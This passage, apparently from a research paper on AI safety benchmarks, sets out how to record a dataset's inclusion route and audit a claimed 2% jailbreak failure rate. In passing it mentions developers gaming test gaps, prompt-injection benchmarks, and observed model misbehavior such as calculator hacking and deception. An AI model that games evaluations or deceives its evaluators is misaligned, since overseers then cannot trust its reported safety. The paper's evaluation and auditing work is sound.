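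For prompts that could help someone cause serious harm, the count alone is useful. In the example, legal review removed 300 of 5,100 prompts, or 5.9%, so a reader can calculate that those prompts could change the failure rate on the 5,100 by at most 5.9 percentage points, whatever their wording. A category label can give an attacker a hint, so a broad label like "biological" is safer than the name of a technique.

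The item-level record also creates a new risk because it shows which prompts passed the third filter, meaning that at least one reference model didn't refuse them. If the company published that field with the prompts, it would give attackers a list of requests that may work. The company should therefore keep the link between prompts and filter results private, even for prompts that are harmless to publish on their own.

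### Gaming and labor

A developer could use the record to find gaps in the test. If every prompt is in English, for example, it might spend less on safety in other languages and still score well. But withholding this information would protect users poorly, because many developers could learn it from a practice set or from contractors, while a hospital in Brazil that relies on the score would be less likely to find out. The builder can publish the exclusion and add a small private test in other languages, which gives developers a reason not to neglect those languages.

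Builders can game the record too, for example by carefully defining the target population only after seeing which definition suits the results. Gebru and colleagues say their datasheets aren't meant to prove what a dataset contains, and the same is true of a self-written inclusion-route record. Recording and dating the target population and filter rules before the first test makes gaming harder, but a builder can still try several filters privately and record only the last.

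The most common objection will probably be the work involved. Reuel and colleagues argue that filling in forms by hand duplicates effort and that few such forms have come into wide use. Their own system extracts the information automatically. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to think about their choices as they answer. Each position suits different fields of the inclusion route. The program that removes duplicates can record how many prompts went in and came out, and software can assign source codes and families. A person has to define the target population and estimate what the sources leave out.

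The item-level record for the invented dataset would be a spreadsheet with 6,000 rows and six columns besides the prompt's identifier, most of which software could fill in. The check sample takes more work, since it adds 280 prompts, or 14%, to every test of 2,000, and someone may have to grade the answers. A small team that can't do this much testing could test a random subset of the 280 and adjust the weights. It should still save the discarded prompts where it can do so safely and legally, because nobody can draw a check sample from deleted prompts.

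## Checking a claim about generalization against the record

Suppose the company with 6,000 candidate prompts finishes its test, finds 37 failures among the 1,850 scored prompts, and announces that 2% of harmful requests succeed against its chatbot. An auditor with access to the record can check that claim in seven steps:

1. Restate the claim and name the population it describes.
2. Trace the routes by which prompts entered the dataset.
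3. Find groups of requests that had no chance of entering.
4. Recompute the score for each route.
5. Bound the effect of missing outcomes.
6. Compare the result with an independent source.
7. State the strongest claim that survives.

The auditor restates the claim before seeing the recomputed scores, because an auditor who has already seen them may be tempted to pick a population that suits them. According to the record, the target population is forbidden requests that users type in any language from June to December 2026. The full claim is therefore that the model will comply with 2% of those requests.

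### Routes and gaps

The auditor traces each source's route through the record and checks whether any step favored prompts that the model was more likely to fail. The third filter probably did, because it removed 2,800 prompts that three other models had all refused, and a new model is likely to refuse most of those too.

An audit of MSSBench by Barrios and Barrios (2026), *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, shows what this step can uncover. The benchmark's chat section pairs photographs with users' requests. A question about how to photograph trains is harmless if the user is above a rail yard but dangerous if the user is standing on the track, and the model has to tell the two apart. The builders took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. The web images are usually larger. A rule that labels a scene unsafe if the image's longest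 side is over 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, and only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, clearly did better (88.4%).

The models didn't necessarily rely on image size. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size, the two best open models separated safe from unsafe scenes almost as well as before. On 88 pairs of photographs matched for size, the rule fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. But until someone traced the two sources, a high score on the full set was weak evidence that a model had understood the scene.

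The invented record lists two groups with no chance of entering the dataset: requests in other languages, which make up about 35% of the target, and attacks spread over several messages. The auditor can infer a third group from the dates. The last prompts entered the pool in March 2026, so the pool may lack kinds of misuse that appeared later.

### Recomputing the 2%

The auditor can use the source codes to split the 37 failures by route. Suppose the split is as follows. The last two rows assume that the model would have failed on blocked prompts at the same rate as on scored prompts from the same source, and that it never fails on the 2,800 dropped prompts.

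| | Contractors | Reused | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 950 | 290 | 610 | 1,850 |
| Failures | 28 | 1 | 8 | 37 |
| Failure rate | 2.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Left after legal review | 2,050 | 1,050 | 1,700 | 4,800 |
| Estimated failures among these | 31 | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| Estimated rate | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Without the contractors' prompts, the 2% would be 1.0%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found a similar effect in real data by repeatedly building sets of 1,000 items, using four ways of choosing the mix. The mix changed the scores and sometimes changed which of two models scored higher.

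The assumption about the dropped prompts comes from the check sample of 280, on which the model never failed. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 280 draws would be about (1 − *p*)²⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.06%. At that upper bound, the dropped prompts would contain about 30 failures, and the failure rate over all 4,800 prompts would be about 1.5%.

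The 150 blocked prompts add more uncertainty than the 2,800 dropped ones. If the model would have passed all 150, and the dropped prompts contain no failures, the failure rate over the 4,800 is still about 0.8%. If it would have failed all 150, the rate is 3.9%, or 4.5% with failures among the dropped prompts at their upper bound. The auditor could narrow this range by asking the provider to let the 150 prompts through for testing.

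Neither 0.8% nor 1.5% describes real attempts at misuse, because the check sample corrects only for the last filter.

### What a clean result can rule out

Kaur applies the same formula to a test the size of AdvBench. If a model fails on none of the 520 prompts, its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

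Kaur defends safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a model answers 458 prompts without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise tenfold. For the same shift between rates of one in 20,000 and one in 10,000, the test needs about 46,000 prompts. A test of 458 prompts is easy to arrange, but 46,000 is far more than any of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed contains.

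All these figures assume approximately independent trials and apply only to the distribution the prompts came from. That distribution can be narrow. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries, in both wording and meaning.

The queries represent ordinary use, so this comparison can't show how closely benchmarks such as AdvBench resemble what real attackers type. A difference in wording also doesn't imply a difference in failure rates, since a model may refuse two very different requests equally reliably.

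To keep claims within these limits, Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a laboratory would complete for each model and category of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. It covers:

- the threat, the method of looking for failures and what counts as one trial
- exact numbers of trials and failures, and how many answers the model gave to each prompt
- the correlation within families of prompts, with upper bounds that ignore it and allow for it
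- how often the same method finds failures in a model known to have the problem, and in one with acceptable risk
- the distance from each kind of traffic, and the results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks
- the strongest claim the test supports, and whether the failure may be too rare for testing to rule out

The definition of a trial prevents a common exaggeration of how many were run. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. The comparison with a known bad model is just as important, because a clean result is weak evidence if the test would have missed the problem anyway. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how many failures their tests find in them.

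The template has no field for filters or blocked prompts. The company could fill in all 22 fields without mentioning the 2,800 prompts it dropped, so an auditor needs the inclusion-route record as well.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

For the sixth step, an auditor without access to real traffic will usually use another benchmark for comparison. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how well such comparisons work. They took five safety benchmarks that base their categories on AI companies' usage policies, ran all the prompts on 13 open models, and graded every answer with each benchmark's scorer, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

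They then measured how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models within a category of harm, and how similarly a single benchmark ranked them in that category and in its other categories. Both figures are correlations, and a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. If the second figure is higher, the ranking depends more on the benchmark than on the kind of harm.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Same benchmark, different categories |
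|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass this test and the rest fail, but with only 13 models, the small differences among the first seven rows mean little. The large gap is between those seven and the last three, where the benchmarks often disagreed about which models were safer. Privacy prompts, for example, included questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal personal information. Some scorers counted any substantial explanation as harmful, while others required practical instructions.

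If the model did well on fraud in the company's own test but badly on another benchmark, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. A similar disagreement on privacy could easily arise because the two tests define privacy differently. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmarks that all start from usage policies can share the same gaps.

For 8 of the 13 models, swapping scorers changed the share of answers rated unsafe more than swapping prompts did, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer rated 97% of answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers gave that rating to between about 12% and 45% of the same answers.

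*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording an AI judge's instructions changed HarmBench results by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright but not at all for harassment. An auditor who finds that two benchmarks give conflicting results should therefore grade both sets of answers with the same scorer before attributing the difference to the prompts.

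Benchmarks with similar names may also measure different behavior. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three tests of AI agents on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot danger in records of other agents' work, AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in its tools' output. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the best safety score on AgentHarm but recognized only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Using either score in place of the other would be misleading.

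A pattern found by comparing only a few models may also disappear when more are added. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between safety on AgentHarm and recognizing harmless records in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how far models' relative safety carries over between benchmarks and between the software set-ups around the model. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the question remains open.

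### The claim that survives

The auditor can now replace "2% of harmful requests succeed" with a claim that the evidence supports:

*The model failed on 37 of 1,850 scored prompts. Across the 4,800 English, single-message prompts that passed legal review, we estimate a failure rate of about 0.8%, or 1.5% if the prompts dropped by the last filter fail at their upper bound. These figures assume that the blocked prompts resemble the scored ones. If the model would have failed on every blocked prompt, the rate could be as high as 4.5%. We have no estimate for requests that people actually make.*

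The company may dislike the last sentence because 0.8% sounds better than 2%. But the original claim fails because nothing connects the prompts to real requests, not because its number was too high. The true rate for those requests could be above 4.5%.

Without the record, the auditor would have only the scored prompts and the model's answers. They could confirm the 37 failures and see that every prompt was in English, but they could not discover that the company had dropped 2,800 prompts that other models refused, that a filter had blocked another 150, or that contractors had written most of the prompts the model failed. They also could not tell whether 2% was too high or too low for the original pool.

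Many auditors would have even less information. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI companies found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. A 2% failure rate reported without those numbers could mean 37 failures in 1,850 prompts, compatible with a true rate of roughly 1.4% to 2.7%, or one failure in 50, compatible with a true rate of 0.05% to almost 11%.

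### Building the dataset again

A more demanding test is to have another team build a new dataset by the same written inclusion route. If the model scores about the same on both datasets, the result doesn't depend on a particular set of prompts.

The best-known example comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs. They took new images from the original sources and gave annotators the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set, but the models' ranking barely changed.

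Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance was too small to explain it, because the margin of error was only about one point. Developers might have tuned their models to the old test images, but newer models generally lost less accuracy than older ones, even though their developers had had the most opportunity to do this. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new images. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images for the new ImageNet set, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original.

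Part of that difference came from the rebuilding. Recht and colleagues carefully followed a well-documented procedure and tried to match the new images to the old ones by how often annotators agreed that an image fitted its label. But votes from a few annotators are noisy, so some unclear images seemed clear by chance, which unintentionally made the new test harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) corrected for this bias and reduced the average ImageNet gap from 11.7 points to 3.6.

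For the invented dataset, a second team would hire 30 different contractors, take a new sample from the older datasets, use the same generating model and apply the same filters. The team would also need the contractors' original brief, which the record's fields don't include. If the new set also had 1,850 scored prompts, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.9 percentage points, or more if many prompts belong to families. A new score of 2.6% would be unremarkable, but a score of 6% would mean that something outside the written route, such as one contractor's skill, had affected the result.

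A worse score on the rebuilt set could also mean that the model had trained on the old prompts. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models on original benchmark questions, paraphrases and newly written equivalents. Leaked questions raised scores but seldom changed which models did best. This comparison works only if the new items are equivalent to the old ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), safety filters did much worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones, but the new prompts also disguised their purpose better.

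Splitting one pool of prompts at random takes less work than rebuilding the dataset, but it tests less. AILuminate's practice and official sets come from the same pool, so a model that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. The split can't show whether other writers would have produced harder prompts. However, Ghosh and colleagues report that the three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and types of user. Comparing failure rates by supplier would therefore serve as a partial rebuild with almost no extra work.

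Rebuilding a dataset tests the procedure used to build it but not its coverage. If the original route admits only English prompts, every faithful copy will leave out the same 35% of requests.

### Checking a prediction against later use

Checking whether a test predicted the failure rate in use requires data from real use. The company would write down its prediction, the population and the grading instructions before release, then apply the same grader to a random sample of later conversations. If reviewers found 400 forbidden English requests in that sample and the model had complied with 24, the failure rate would be 6%. That is well above the 4.5% upper limit for the reviewed prompts, so the auditor would conclude that real requests were harder to refuse than the company's prompts.

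OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are the most developed example of this kind of check. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of predicted and later rates. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and a forecast can get that broad pattern right while missing a particular rate badly, as OpenAI's did for calculator hacking. An auditor should also compare the forecasts with a simple guess that the rates will not change, as OpenAI did.

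The later data can also reveal problems missing from the list. After releasing GPT-5.4, the researchers searched real conversations for kinds of misbehavior their categories had missed. They had predicted that none would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 cases, and they found none. The same kind of search would have caught calculator hacking before an earlier release.

Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons because companies keep the logs private. They may also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect problems such as deception. When Williams and colleagues hid that reasoning in their tests with WildChat, the average error for such problems rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

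Benchmark builders often get no information from real use either. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry relied on user logs, feedback and attempts to break their own systems, not on published benchmarks. All five knew that what counts as harm and the kinds of requests people make can change after a benchmark comes out. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

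Only that developer regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiration date. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. Li and colleagues found most of their participants through professional contacts and social media, so these answers can't show how common neglect is. One answer does suggest a reason for it. The developer had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it.
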